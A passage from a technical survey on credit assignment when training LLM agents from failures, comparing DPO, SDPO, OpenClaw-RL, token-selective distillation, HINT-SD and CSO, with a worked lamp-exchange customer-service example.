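is generally zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_\theta$. Return to the stock check, and suppose the data come from a policy that used the function 80% of the time, while the model in training now does so 60% of the time. For the log-odds the sum is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6, or +0.2. In a rejected trajectory the update goes against this, which makes the function still less likely and widens the gap with the data. In a preferred trajectory it would pull the model back towards 80%. The coefficient $1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ shrinks as the model learns to tell the pair apart, so the drift slows down, but collecting more pairs from the old policy doesn't remove it. What was noise under GRPO has become a systematic error.

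DPO can also lower the probability of preferred trajectories along with the rejected ones. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), which applies DPO to whole multi-turn trajectories, cites earlier work that found this effect. It describes a variant that adds ordinary imitation of the preferred trajectory as a promising remedy.

An alternative is to keep the two sides of a pair as similar as possible. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) builds pairs only at steps where a different action turns a failed attempt into a successful one. Both actions follow the same history, and the turns after the mistake are excluded from the loss. This removes the problem with turns 5 to 10, though fixed data can still contain other systematic differences. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which also compares single actions, found it useful to rewrite each trajectory in several tool-call formats,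 because differences in format could otherwise dominate the gradient.

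## The case for giving feedback on every action

Researchers first gave feedback on every step to models that solve mathematics problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the individual steps of a model's solutions as right or wrong, then used the marks to train a process reward model, which scores each step. It picked correct solutions from many candidates more often than a model trained only on final answers. Marking steps by hand is expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2024) automated it. A model finished each solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depended on how often those attempts reached the right answer. The critic in the Diluted Doors experiments works in much the same way.

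These early process reward models were extra models to train and store, and they gave each step only a number, which carries no information about what a better action would have been. Since early 2026, the case for feedback on every action has relied more on written feedback, which can include that information.

### Why dense feedback might find the fault by itself

An outcome reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. If the agent completes the lamp exchange a quarter of the time, the outcome of an attempt carries about 0.81 bits on average, which must be spread over ten turns and perhaps thousands of tokens. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits. About 96% of groups of four attempts would then contain no success, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. Outcome-based training also gets no training signal from the text the environment returns after each turn,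 such as a product record, an error message or a customer's complaint.

Most of the turns this text would apply to were fine, so using all of it could dilute the correction. But a distillation loss is zero wherever the feedback leaves the teacher's prediction unchanged. If a good teacher's predictions differ from the student's only where the student made a mistake, a loss on every token trains the student only on its mistakes. Nobody has to find the mistake first or risk picking the wrong turn, as a reviewer who blamed turn 9 of the lamp exchange would. This argument is attractive, but it depends almost entirely on how closely the differences between the teacher's and student's predictions match the student's mistakes.

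### SDPO

In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned this argument into an algorithm, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model first answers a question $x$ with a response $y$, and the environment returns feedback $f$. This may be an error message, or a correct solution if another attempt at the same question succeeded. The same model, now acting as teacher, then gets the question and the feedback together. It doesn't write a new answer. The training program only computes what probability the teacher would have given to each possible token at each point in the old answer, which is much faster than generating text. The loss is the KL divergence that Yeo and colleagues later applied to single turns, here summed over the tokens of the whole answer. Its gradient has the form of a policy gradient in which every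 candidate token $v$ at every position $t$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. At turn 4 of the lamp exchange, suppose a note lowers the probability of the mains lamp from 0.75 to 0.10 and raises the probability of the battery lamp from 0.25 to 0.90. If we treat each lamp as a single token, the advantages are about −2.0 and +1.3. The update raises the probability of the battery lamp even though the agent never picked it.

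Hübotter and colleagues made the method practical with a few changes. They compute separate advantages only for the student's 100 most likely tokens and group the rest together. They also had to keep the teacher from changing too fast, for instance by averaging its weights over time. In one set of programming runs, averaging gave 49.3% accuracy. When the teacher instead copied the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

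They illustrate sparse disagreement by asking Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model returned `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which is correct. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model scored its old answer again with this feedback in its input, most tokens kept roughly the same probability. The disagreement was concentrated around the end of the range, so the model located the part that has to change without seeing a corrected solution.

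This example is about as favourable as possible. The answer is very short, the feedback states the change directly, and almost nothing comes after the mistake. In the lamp exchange, by contrast, six more turns follow the mistake, and Huang and Zhu's measurements suggest that after the first error, a teacher's advice is no longer related to the quality of the agent's actions.

### What SDPO achieved, and where the gain came from

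The clearest result is on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest-style programming problems. The feedback resembles that of a coding website and includes details such as the error type, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them, so the comparison seems to measure learning on these problems more than transfer to new ones.

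The other main experiments used science questions and a tool-use test in which the environment gave no text feedback. Successful attempts served as feedback for failed attempts at the same question. Across two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but the results varied considerably by task. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, while in biology GRPO did better with both models. On the tool-use test, the closest of these tasks to agent work, SDPO was 0.8 percentage points ahead with one model and 2.9 behind with the other. Even in this test, the model only has to make the right call in reply to a request, with no long interaction.

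More surprisingly, the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the task. Hübotter and colleagues took 19 hard programming problems and trained Qwen3-8B on one problem at a time, using only the feedback on its failed attempts. At the start, the teacher's success rate was zero on 78% of the problems. Yet on the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. Recognising what is wrong with an answer may be easier than writing a correct one. The result is probably the best evidence that feedback can assign useful credit when outcome rewards provide none.

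SDPO's gain over GRPO could come from the extra information in the feedback or from better placement of credit. To separate these, Hübotter and colleagues trained a version that averaged SDPO's advantages over the whole answer, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still clearly beat GRPO. Giving each position its own advantage did better, and giving each likely token at each position its own advantage did best. Good feedback therefore helps even when credit is spread evenly, and finer placement adds to the gain. However, none of these versions left out the tokens where student and teacher nearly agreed, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on them helps or hurts.

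If correcting every action damaged what the model already did well, the damage might show up as forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues tested for this on benchmarks of instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. The original model averaged 43.5. After training, the average was 42.4 with SDPO, 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by the teacher. SDPO learned more than GRPO and forgot slightly less. The differences are small, though, and benchmarks of unrelated skills may not detect damage to the steps the model already got right in the task itself, such as the account lookup at turn 1.

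How well the method works also depends on how well the model uses feedback. SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model, at 0.6 billion parameters, and did worse with an older 1.5-billion-parameter model. Combining the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly hurt larger ones. Hübotter and colleagues note that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of what would raise the expected score. When a weak model misreads the feedback, collecting more attempts won't remove that bias.

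Almost all of this evidence comes from single responses, and Hübotter and colleagues list long tasks and agents as future work. The results still have some relevance to agents, because a response to a programming problem can run to thousands of tokens and contain many steps. But nothing outside the model reacts partway through such a response, whereas an agent's environment reacts after every turn.

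### OpenClaw-RL and feedback after each turn

Two months later, in March 2026, *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented a design that evaluates each action instead of writing one note for a whole trajectory. Every action gets some response, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen, which the paper calls the next state. A judge model looks at each action and its next state and produces up to two kinds of feedback.

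The judge gives two kinds of feedback. The first is a score of −1, 0 or +1, sometimes decided by a majority of several votes, and every turn it evaluates gets one. The second is a hint, which the judge writes only if the next state contains a meaningful correction. A reply of "Thanks, looks good" earns a positive score but no hint, while an error message that points to a particular line may well produce one. The training program adds the hint to the prompt for that turn, and the model with the hint becomes the teacher. The total loss is the equally weighted sum of a GRPO-style loss on the scores and a distillation loss on the hints. So even this method doesn't distil every turn. Wang and colleagues argue that forcing the judge to write hints when there is nothing to correct would make training unstable.

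A bad hint can shift the teacher's probabilities a long way from the student's. To limit this, the judge writes three candidate hints, and the program selects one by comparing the tokens that teacher and student find most likely. If $S_i$ is the set of the student's top $k$ tokens at position $i$, and $S_{i,h}$ is the teacher's set with hint $h$, the program chooses the hint with the largest

$$\sum_i |S_i \cap S_{i,h}|.$$

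Wang and colleagues use $k = 4$ in their main experiments. The rule favours hints that change little. A hint that changed nothing would get a perfect overlap, so the method relies on the judge to rule out empty hints beforehand.

The program also limits the influence of any single token by clipping the difference in log-probability between teacher and student to a range from $-C$ to $C$, where $C$ is 1 or 2 depending on the experiment. With $C = 1$, the advantages of −2.0 and +1.3 for the two lamps would shrink to −1 and +1, while a difference of 0.2 over the wording of a greeting would stay the same. Clipping therefore reduces the weight of the strongest disagreements, which should be the most useful ones according to the argument for dense feedback.

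There were practical reasons for clipping. In one experiment with a tool-using agent, responses kept getting longer, and by the end of training half of them reached the length limit without clipping, compared with a fifth with clipping. Wang and colleagues also found extreme differences in log-probability after hints as general as a request to be more succinct. The model that scored the answers with the hint was larger than the one that wrote them, so the hint may not account for the whole difference. Still, a remark about length doesn't identify any particular token as wrong, so large differences here don't necessarily indicate mistakes.

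The main experiments simulated three people using an AI assistant: a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the assistant to satisfy each person's preferences from its first reply, three times in a row. When all three people shared one model, the averages over five runs were as follows.

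| Training signal | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 |
| Scores only | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 |

The combination was the fastest, but distillation from hints alone was by far the slowest. This is hard to reconcile with the view that rich text is the valuable part and scores are a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowness to the many turns that yield no hint. Hint quality also mattered a great deal. In a separate test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the combined method needed about 12.5 sessions with hints selected by overlap and 16.1 with hints picked at random. Scores alone needed 15.8, so randomly chosen hints brought no benefit.

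These preferences also suit dense feedback unusually well, because avoiding bold text or being friendlier concerns the whole reply, and the judge does not have to find a single wrong turn. The experiments on general agents are more relevant to dilution. Adding the judge's scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools on competition mathematics, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for an agent that operated a graphical interface. Wang and colleagues tested the graphical-interface agent on tasks it had trained on. In a further experiment with a tool-using agent, adding hints worked better than either outcome rewards alone or outcome rewards plus scores. This supports giving feedback on many turns, although the judge decided which turns deserved a hint.

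### Faults that show only later

A judge that works from the next state is likely to miss the mistake at turn 4 of the lamp exchange, because the complaint arrives only after turn 9. The complaint contains the correction the agent needs, but the judge will attach the hint to the confirmation message instead of to turn 4.

Adding the outcome reward to the judge's scores may fix part of this problem. Wang and colleagues do this at each turn, then compare the totals at the same turn number across attempts. Suppose three attempts fail after ten turns and one succeeds after seven, and the judge approves of every turn except turns 9 and 10 of the failures. At turn 4, the total is 2 for the successful attempt and 1 for each failed one. Standardising these totals as GRPO does gives the successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58, the same as using the outcome alone. Only the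 failed attempts reach turns 9 and 10, and their totals are equal, so the advantage there is zero. The judge's scores still don't single out turn 4, but the last two turns are no longer wrongly penalised.

In the personal-assistant experiments, the agent attempted each request only once, so there were no other attempts to compare it with. The judge's score served directly as the advantage. Picking the wrong lamp would have earned +1 there, and the agent would have become more likely to do it again.

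A judge could score actions only after the conversation ends, when it would have the complaint as well as the product record. That would make OpenClaw-RL somewhat less appealing, because it is designed to learn continuously while people use the agent. It would also bring back the task of tracing a failure to its cause, which dense feedback was supposed to make unnecessary. Yeo and colleagues report that adaptations of SDPO and OpenClaw-RL, which they used as baselines, scored lower than their own method, HINT-SD.

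### Whether fewer tokens teach more

Three studies from autumn 2026 directly tested whether a distillation loss should cover every token. All three used math problems answered in a single response, so their results apply to the general principle rather than to agents specifically.

In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on the token probabilities of a separate 4-billion-parameter teacher. In one experiment, they kept a random share of the tokens in each response and averaged the loss over those. Every share they tried from 40% to 90% beat training on all tokens. At 80%, the student scored 38.4% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 30.2% when trained on all tokens. They explain this by saying that too many noisy signals can "dilute" the small student's limited capacity.

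A random subset of tokens gives the same update on average as the full set, with more noise, so the benefit can't have come from which tokens were chosen, and choosing the right actions wouldn't fix this kind of dilution. It's also unclear whether the student's capacity explains the benefit. When the student was as large as the teacher, training on a random 30% of tokens still scored 72.6%, against 71.2% for training on all of them. This gain is much smaller, but it doesn't quite disappear, as the paper's introduction says it does.

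The next experiment by Zhao, Xin and colleagues more seriously challenges the idea that disagreement reveals mistakes, because some of the strongest disagreement was the least useful to learn from. The method scores each token the student wrote by the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This ratio is the same whether the student gives the token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher 0.8, or the student 0.0001 and the teacher 0.001, although in the second case both models rate the token as very unlikely. When the researchers kept the 10% of tokens with the largest ratios, the student's accuracy reached only 25.6%. About a fifth of those tokens had a probability of at most 1% under both models, but they accounted for half of the total signal. Replacing these low-probability tokens with other high-ratio tokens raised accuracy to 38.4%.

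Their final method ranks tokens by a mixture of the log ratio and the plain difference in probability. Using only the top-ranked 40% of tokens, it beat standard distillation on all tokens by up to 5.25 percentage points on average over seven benchmarks. It beat the best all-token variant, which limits extreme ratios but keeps every token, by at most 1.24 points. A loss that limits extreme ratios may therefore provide much of the benefit of selection while still covering every token.

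Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, studied a different form of distillation. They measured how reinforcement learning had changed a small model's token probabilities and trained larger students to change in the same direction. Restricting training to the 10% of positions where the small model had changed most raised average accuracy on recent competition problems from 46.36% to 47.31% across eight combinations of models, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.40 to 1.54 points. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations and was unchanged in the other.

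In a more detailed test with one student, they divided the positions into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. Training on the group with the largest changes gave a score of 52.9% on the validation problems, compared with 51.3% for all positions and 51.2% for a random tenth. Training on any of the three groups with the smallest changes left the student worse than before. These positions may do less harm in ordinary training, where they are mixed with better ones. In the test, each group had a whole training run to itself, and the program averaged the loss over only the positions it kept. The results for all positions and for the random tenth suggest that most of the extra supervision is redundant rather than harmful.

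The study closest to SDPO gives the weakest support for selection. In *Learning What to Distill* (2026), Liang, Zhang and Gao used self-distillation, with a reference solution in the teacher's input. They weighted each token from 0 to 1 according to the student's uncertainty and its disagreement with the teacher, rather than dropping tokens outright. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

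| Model size | All tokens equally | Weighted tokens | Best half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 40.85% | 41.48% | 35.71% |
| 4 billion | 61.49% | 62.07% | 59.46% |
| 8 billion | 64.64% | 64.85% | 62.15% |

Weighting gained 0.2 to 0.6 points. Keeping only the best half of tokens did worse than using every token in all nine combinations of model and competition. But Liang and colleagues point out that this method also reversed the direction of the KL divergence, so selection may not be the cause. Their own gain also looks fragile. When they tested six settings for the share of tokens to emphasise, using the smallest model and one competition, only one beat equal weights.

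Together, the studies make it hard to argue that every token should be treated the same, but they don't show that dense supervision does much harm. Selecting tokens helped most with an external teacher and a noisy loss, and helped little in self-distillation. The studies also concern tokens rather than whole turns. A faulty turn may contain hundreds of tokens, and most may be ordinary wording that a token-level rule would discard.

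### When a record of failure makes the failure more likely

SDPO and OpenClaw-RL both assume that a model which reads about its mistake will move away from it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, an August study of six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, found the opposite. Gumaan took a point in a task just before a tool call $a$ that was going to fail, and measured how likely the model was to write that call. The second measurement came after the usual record, the call itself plus the error message $o$, had been added to the conversation $C$. The difference is

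$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o),$$

which should be positive if the record discourages the call. It was negative on average for every model. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't report success or failure. Most of the effect remained. About 83% of it came from having the text of the call in the conversation, where the model could copy it. More informative error messages made almost no difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls.

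Gumaan did not study training, but if the feedback given to SDPO's teacher consists of the failed call and its error message, then $-G$ is exactly SDPO's advantage for that call, summed over its tokens. That advantage averaged about +17 for these models in the tool-calling tasks, so SDPO with such a teacher would reinforce the mistake it was supposed to correct.

Hübotter and colleagues saw a milder form of this in a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Their standard prompt for the teacher leaves out the failed attempt. When they included it, the teacher's own new answers produced the same output as the failed attempt 30.0% of the time, up from 10.1%, and the trained student reached 44.5% accuracy instead of 48.3%. The student started at 27.9%, so at this size the feedback was still useful overall.

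For a single response, the remedy is to leave the attempt out of the prompt. An agent's earlier calls can't be left out in the same way, because its later turns depend on them. Suppose an agent repeats a call that has just failed, and the teacher gets the same history plus a hint. In Gumaan's tests, an error message with a corrective hint lowered the log-probability of the repeated call by only 0.2 more than the ordinary message did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A teacher whose probabilities changed so little would barely correct the student.

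Larger models may not have this problem. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family Gumaan tested, though the study provides no evidence about models above 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing the failed call in the history with a short description of what went wrong also removed 76% of the effect, and a training program could make the same substitution in the teacher's input.

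## Correcting only the actions that caused the failure

If most turns in a failed attempt need no correction, training can leave them out. Yeo and colleagues, who make this case most fully, call the problem relevance sparsity. Only a few actions in a failed trajectory need to change, because the others were either right or followed from an earlier mistake. They argue that supervising every turn wastes computation and can add noisy updates. Errors also tend to appear some turns after the action that caused them, so feedback given where the failure becomes visible may correct a consequence and leave the cause alone, as a correction at turn 9 of the lamp exchange would.

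A method based on this view must first find the faulty turns. A model can identify them from the record of the failed attempt, or the training program can replace an action, let the agent continue, and check whether it now succeeds. Replacing actions takes more computation, but it tests whether the original action caused the failure.

### Letting the model name its own mistakes

HINT-SD, which Yeo and colleagues published in May 2026, extends the one-turn correction in the lamp example to several turns. The agent attempts each training task four times. For each failed attempt, the model reads the whole trajectory, identifies one to three faulty turns, and writes a short correction for each. The student then trains to match the feedback-conditioned teacher only on the tokens of the actions in those turns.

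Let $\ell_i(f)$ be the distillation loss for action $i$ given earlier, summed over the action's tokens, when the teacher reads the note $f$ just before that action. If $\mathcal I$ is the set of named turns and $f_i$ is the correction for turn $i$, the total loss for a failed attempt is

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal I} \ell_i(f_i).$$

Turns that the model didn't identify as causing the failure don't contribute to training. In practice, the teacher is a slowly updated average of the student's weights and also generates the corrections, so the method doesn't need a larger model.

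In one AppWorld task, the agent had to start a Spotify playlist long enough for the day's workout. It logged in and stored the response, but at turn 14 it searched for playlists without an access token, and at turn 15 it tried to read the token from a variable that didn't exist. The two corrections were to add the token to the call and to take it from the stored login response. In the case of the invented booking number, the model identified turns 4, 5 and 7 and corrected each separately.

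Yeo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They ran each test task four times. The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks on which at least one of the four runs succeeded, both in percent.

| Method | BFCL v3, average | BFCL v3, best of four | AppWorld, average | AppWorld, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.94 | 36.25 | 5.98 | 13.85 |
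| GRPO | 31.56 | 41.25 | 7.49 | 15.21 |
| SDPO, full trajectory | 30.78 | 40.00 | 9.74 | 19.32 |
| OpenClaw-RL, every turn | 28.28 | 45.00 | 7.65 | 12.31 |
| HINT-SD, first faulty turn only | 36.25 | 43.13 | 16.54 | 29.40 |
| HINT-SD, up to three turns | 41.88 | 48.75 | 18.46 | 31.11 |

These margins are large compared with the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was at most 0.92 points. With two older models, the method also beat the best alternative on BFCL v3, by 7.0 points at 3 billion parameters and 12.2 at 7 billion. Training was also faster and used less memory than with feedback on every turn. A training step took 37 seconds, compared with 85 for OpenClaw-RL, and peak memory fell from 126 to 85 gigabytes.

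Training on the whole trajectory still improved the agent. The SDPO baseline scored 4.8 points higher than the untrained model on BFCL v3 and 3.8 points higher on AppWorld. If irrelevant turns diluted its correction, they reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it.

Correcting one turn per failure beat every baseline's average, and allowing up to three turns added another 5.6 points on BFCL v3. The second gain is a little puzzling because there may have been few extra turns. In a later check, the model identified 765 turns in 631 failed BFCL v3 attempts, about 1.2 per attempt, though the rate during training may have differed. The two versions also used different prompts, one for the first mistake and the other for the problematic steps, so the gain may have come from better choices of turns as well as more of them.

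### Three differences in one comparison

The comparison with SDPO is the main evidence that selecting turns helps, and it changes more than the selection. The baseline puts one note $f$ about the whole failure at the top of the conversation. With the same divergence, its loss would be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \tilde\ell_i(f),$$

where the tilde marks that the teacher reads the note at the start of the task instead of just before action $i$.

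HINT-SD trains on fewer turns, but it also uses different text and puts it in a different place. The text can differ greatly. In an AppWorld task about compressing photo folders, the note on the whole failure dealt with a late login error and recommended using the full email address. The turn-level corrections dealt with a forbidden module at turn 1, a nonexistent function at turn 3 and a missing access token at turn 5. An agent could learn more from those corrections than from the note, wherever they were placed.

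Two further runs would have separated these factors. The first would have kept the turn-level corrections but trained on all turns. The second would have trained on as many turns as the original method, but chosen them at random and used a correction written for each. Yeo and colleagues report neither run, so their results don't show how much of the 11-point lead over SDPO on BFCL v3 comes from choosing the right turns.

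With the environment's own output as feedback instead of written corrections, the method scored 36.25% on BFCL v3, still 5.5 points above SDPO, so better-written feedback can't fully explain the improvement. The quality of the writing does matter, since corrections from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, raised the score to 48.59%.

They also tested the position of the feedback directly, but without training. For each failed attempt, the model wrote one correction and named one turn. In one condition, the agent restarted the task with the correction at the beginning. In the other, the program replayed the failed attempt up to the named turn, inserted the correction there and let the agent continue. Compared with the same kind of run without the correction, adding it at the beginning raised the success rate on BFCL v3 by 2.68 points, and adding it at the named turn raised the rate by 8.67 points.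 On AppWorld, the gains were 0.44 and 2.16 points.

This supports putting a correction next to the action it concerns. The test somewhat favors this placement, because advice such as "add the token to this call" means little to an agent that hasn't yet made a call. The gains are also small. On AppWorld, a correction at the named turn rescued about two more attempts in every hundred. Yet training on such corrections tripled the AppWorld score, so a correction can evidently be useful for training even if it rarely rescues the attempt it came from.

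The named turns were spread widely over the BFCL v3 conversations. Turns 1 to 3 accounted for 36.7%, turns 4 to 8 for 44.8%, and later turns for 18.5%. During training, the share at turn 9 or later rose from 14.0% to 24.5%, presumably because the agent made fewer early mistakes. A fixed rule, such as always correcting the opening turns, would miss most of the named turns.

Yeo and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to check the 765 named turns. It classified 90.7% of them as relevant to the failure. Explicit execution errors, such as a call that returned an error message, made up 58.2% of the named turns, and errors of reasoning or of keeping track of the situation made up 32.5%. GPT-5.4-mini also made its own list of faulty turns from the full trajectories. The two models chose the same turn for 85.4% of the execution errors but only 57.4% of the reasoning errors. Counting choices one turn apart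 as matches raised agreement to 92.6% for execution errors and 85.1% for reasoning errors.

No person checked GPT-5.4-mini's list, and HINT-SD trains only on the named turn, so agreement to within one turn isn't good enough. More than half the targets were failed calls with an immediate error message, which a judge looking at one turn at a time should also catch. The wrong lamp at turn 4 is harder to catch because it produces no such message.

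### Checking that a correction changes the outcome

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (February 2026) introduces Critical Step Optimization (CSO), which tests each proposed correction by carrying it out. The paper applies CSO to CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent that browses the web, reads files and writes code.

CSO starts from the agent's failed attempts. At every turn, a stronger expert model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) proposes five alternative actions, then scores the agent's action and each alternative from 0 to 1. A turn becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65. For each high-scoring alternative, the program substitutes it for the agent's action and has the agent continue to the end. The program keeps the pair only if the agent now succeeds, with the alternative as the preferred action and the original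 as the dispreferred one. DPO then trains on that single turn, with the history before it as the prompt.

In the lamp exchange, the attempt would still fail with a better message at turn 9, because the agent has already submitted the exchange. The program would therefore discard the pair. Picking the battery lamp at turn 4 would lead to success. Asking the customer at turn 7 to confirm "the black mains-powered lamp" might also lead to success, if the customer objects and the agent goes back. The check can accept both turns, so nobody has to decide which was the real mistake.

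Having the agent finish the attempt also ensures that the correction helps this particular agent. If an expert proposes an excellent search strategy that the agent can't carry out, the proposal fails the check.

CSO was tested on 103 text-only questions from GAIA and on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 difficult web-research tasks, and compared with three other ways of building preference pairs for the same agent.

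- ETO (Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization) contrasts a whole successful trajectory from the expert with a whole failed one from the agent.
- Step-wise DPO builds pairs at every step from the judge's scores, with the same judge as CSO.
- IPR (Iterative Process Refinement) contrasts steps from successful trajectories with the corresponding steps of failed ones.

| Method | GAIA, 103 questions | XBench-DeepSearch |
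|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 35.9% | 23% |
| ETO | 38.9% | 22% |
| Step-wise DPO | 38.9% | 25% |
| IPR | 44.6% | 24% |
| CSO | 49.5% | 29% |

The ranking fits the view that supervision should be narrow, but the test sets are small. CSO leads IPR by about five questions on GAIA and step-wise DPO by four tasks on XBench-DeepSearch. The scores come from three runs, which reduces the effect of chance in the agent's behaviour but not in the choice of questions. On the hardest GAIA questions, CSO did no better than IPR.

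### Fewer turns or better corrections

CSO's ablations help explain why it worked. The full method trained on 671 pairs. Skipping the check and training on every pair that the judge favoured raised the number of pairs to 4,126 and lowered accuracy on GAIA to 43.6%. Keeping the check but skipping the judge gave 1,967 pairs and an accuracy of 48.5%, about one question below the full method.

Tripling the number of pairs therefore lowered the score very little when every pair had passed the check, whereas adding pairs that hadn't passed lowered it by nearly six points. This suggests that CSO helps mainly because its corrections are right, and only slightly, if at all, because they are few. Of the kinds of dilution distinguished earlier, wrong feedback seems to explain the damage better than a smaller share of the update does.

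The paper also reports that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of trajectory steps, though the basis for this figure isn't entirely clear. It matches the share of the judge's pairs that survived the check (671 of 4,126), so the supervised share of all turns in the failed attempts may be lower.

Even with the check, the program can pick the wrong turn, because the agent's later choices vary from run to run and a run may succeed by luck. Suppose the program replaces the harmless turn 2 of the lamp exchange with five equally harmless alternatives. If the agent picks the right lamp a quarter of the time anyway, the chance that at least one of the five runs succeeds is $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 76%. If one does, training would favour one way of opening an order over another for no reason. The judge reduces this risk by ruling out turns where the original action was good. Some of the 1,967 pairs collected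 without the judge probably came from lucky runs, though they seem to have done little harm.

The filter could also miss a well-formed call based on a wrong choice because of how the judge scores calls. The judge's instructions assign 35% of the score to correct code, 25% to relevance to the task, and the rest to logical progression, use of information and planning. The call at turn 4 has perfect code and follows sensibly from turn 3. If the judge applied the weights literally, the call could score about 0.5 even with no credit for relevance or use of information, and that score is too high for turn 4 to become a candidate.

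CSO also depends on an expert model that is better than the one in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert, scores 62.1% on the same GAIA questions. When both sides of each pair came from the agent itself, accuracy reached only 42.7%, and about half of the improvement was lost. An open model can replace the commercial one, with a smaller gain. On the easiest GAIA questions, an open model with 235 billion parameters raised the agent from 46.2% to 56.4%, while Claude raised it to 61.5%. Access to an expert isn't enough by itself, since ETO used complete expert solutions and gained only three points.

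The check uses fewer tokens than one might expect. Excluding the agent's own attempts, one round of CSO used about 168 million tokens, compared with 141 million for step-wise DPO and 212 million for ETO. The breakdown for CSO lists scoring and verification runs but not the expert's five proposals per turn, so the real total may be higher. The comparison also omits IPR, which in its original form uses many tokens because it continues the task from every step.

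The differences between the methods widened with further rounds of training, each of which used new failures collected from the updated agent. On the easiest GAIA questions, CSO reached 61.5% by round 2 and stayed there in round 3, while IPR levelled off at 56.4%. ETO improved at first, but by round 3 it had fallen below the agent's score before any preference training.

The paper attributes ETO's decline to penalising every step of a failed attempt, which makes the agent unlearn correct actions. One would expect this effect from whole-trajectory pairs, because the updates on later turns don't cancel. But the paper doesn't measure whether correct actions became less likely. ETO's pairs also contrast an expert's writing with the agent's, so the agent could have learned to imitate superficial features of the expert's style. Style is unlikely to be the full explanation, because CSO's pairs have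 the same contrast within a single turn and CSO didn't decline. The reported percentages imply that this level has only 39 questions, so the curves for all three methods are rough.

### Mistakes that the agent can still recover from

The faulty turn isn't always the best one to correct. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, look instead for the first irrecoverable step, the point after which the agent no longer succeeds. They find it by binary search, keeping the first half of a failed attempt and having the agent finish it several times. If any of these runs succeeds, the attempt was still recoverable at that point, and the search moves to the later half. Otherwise it moves to the earlier half. An attempt of 64 steps needs about six tests.

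In the lamp exchange, the first irrecoverable step depends on the agent. If it never notices the wrong lamp, that step is turn 4. If it sometimes gives the full product name at turn 7 and the customer objects, the attempt is recoverable until the agent submits the exchange at turn 8. Correcting turn 8 would teach the agent to check before it takes an action it can't undo, which is useful but doesn't correct the original misreading.

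Liang and colleagues also ran a comparison that HINT-SD lacks. They took attempts that had failed in all 16 continuations, repaired one step in each and had the agent try again. Repairing the first irrecoverable step led to many more recoveries than repairing a random error. This is good evidence that the choice of step matters when repairing an attempt, but it doesn't directly show that the choice matters in training. Their training method still uses every step. It gives each one a mixture of local and whole-trajectory credit, then allows larger penalties from the critical step to the end of the attempt.

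*CARL* (2025) uses the agent's own uncertainty to choose which actions to train on. It treats a situation as critical if the agent's probabilities are spread over several competing actions, and it leaves the actions from all other situations out of the update. This saves computation and requires no judge. But an agent can be confident in a wrong action. An agent that gives the mains lamp a probability of 0.99 at turn 4 has a serious problem, and a filter based on uncertainty would probably skip it.

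### Finding the fault inside a single answer

*Beyond Imitation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on single-response reasoning tasks that keeps the feedback the same and changes only where the loss applies. The paper introduces Reflective On-policy Self-Distillation (ROSD), in which the model compares each wrong answer with the shortest correct answer to the same question. The model then explains the mistake in writing and quotes the first sentence that went wrong. The teacher receives the explanation, and the loss applies from the quoted sentence to the end of the answer.

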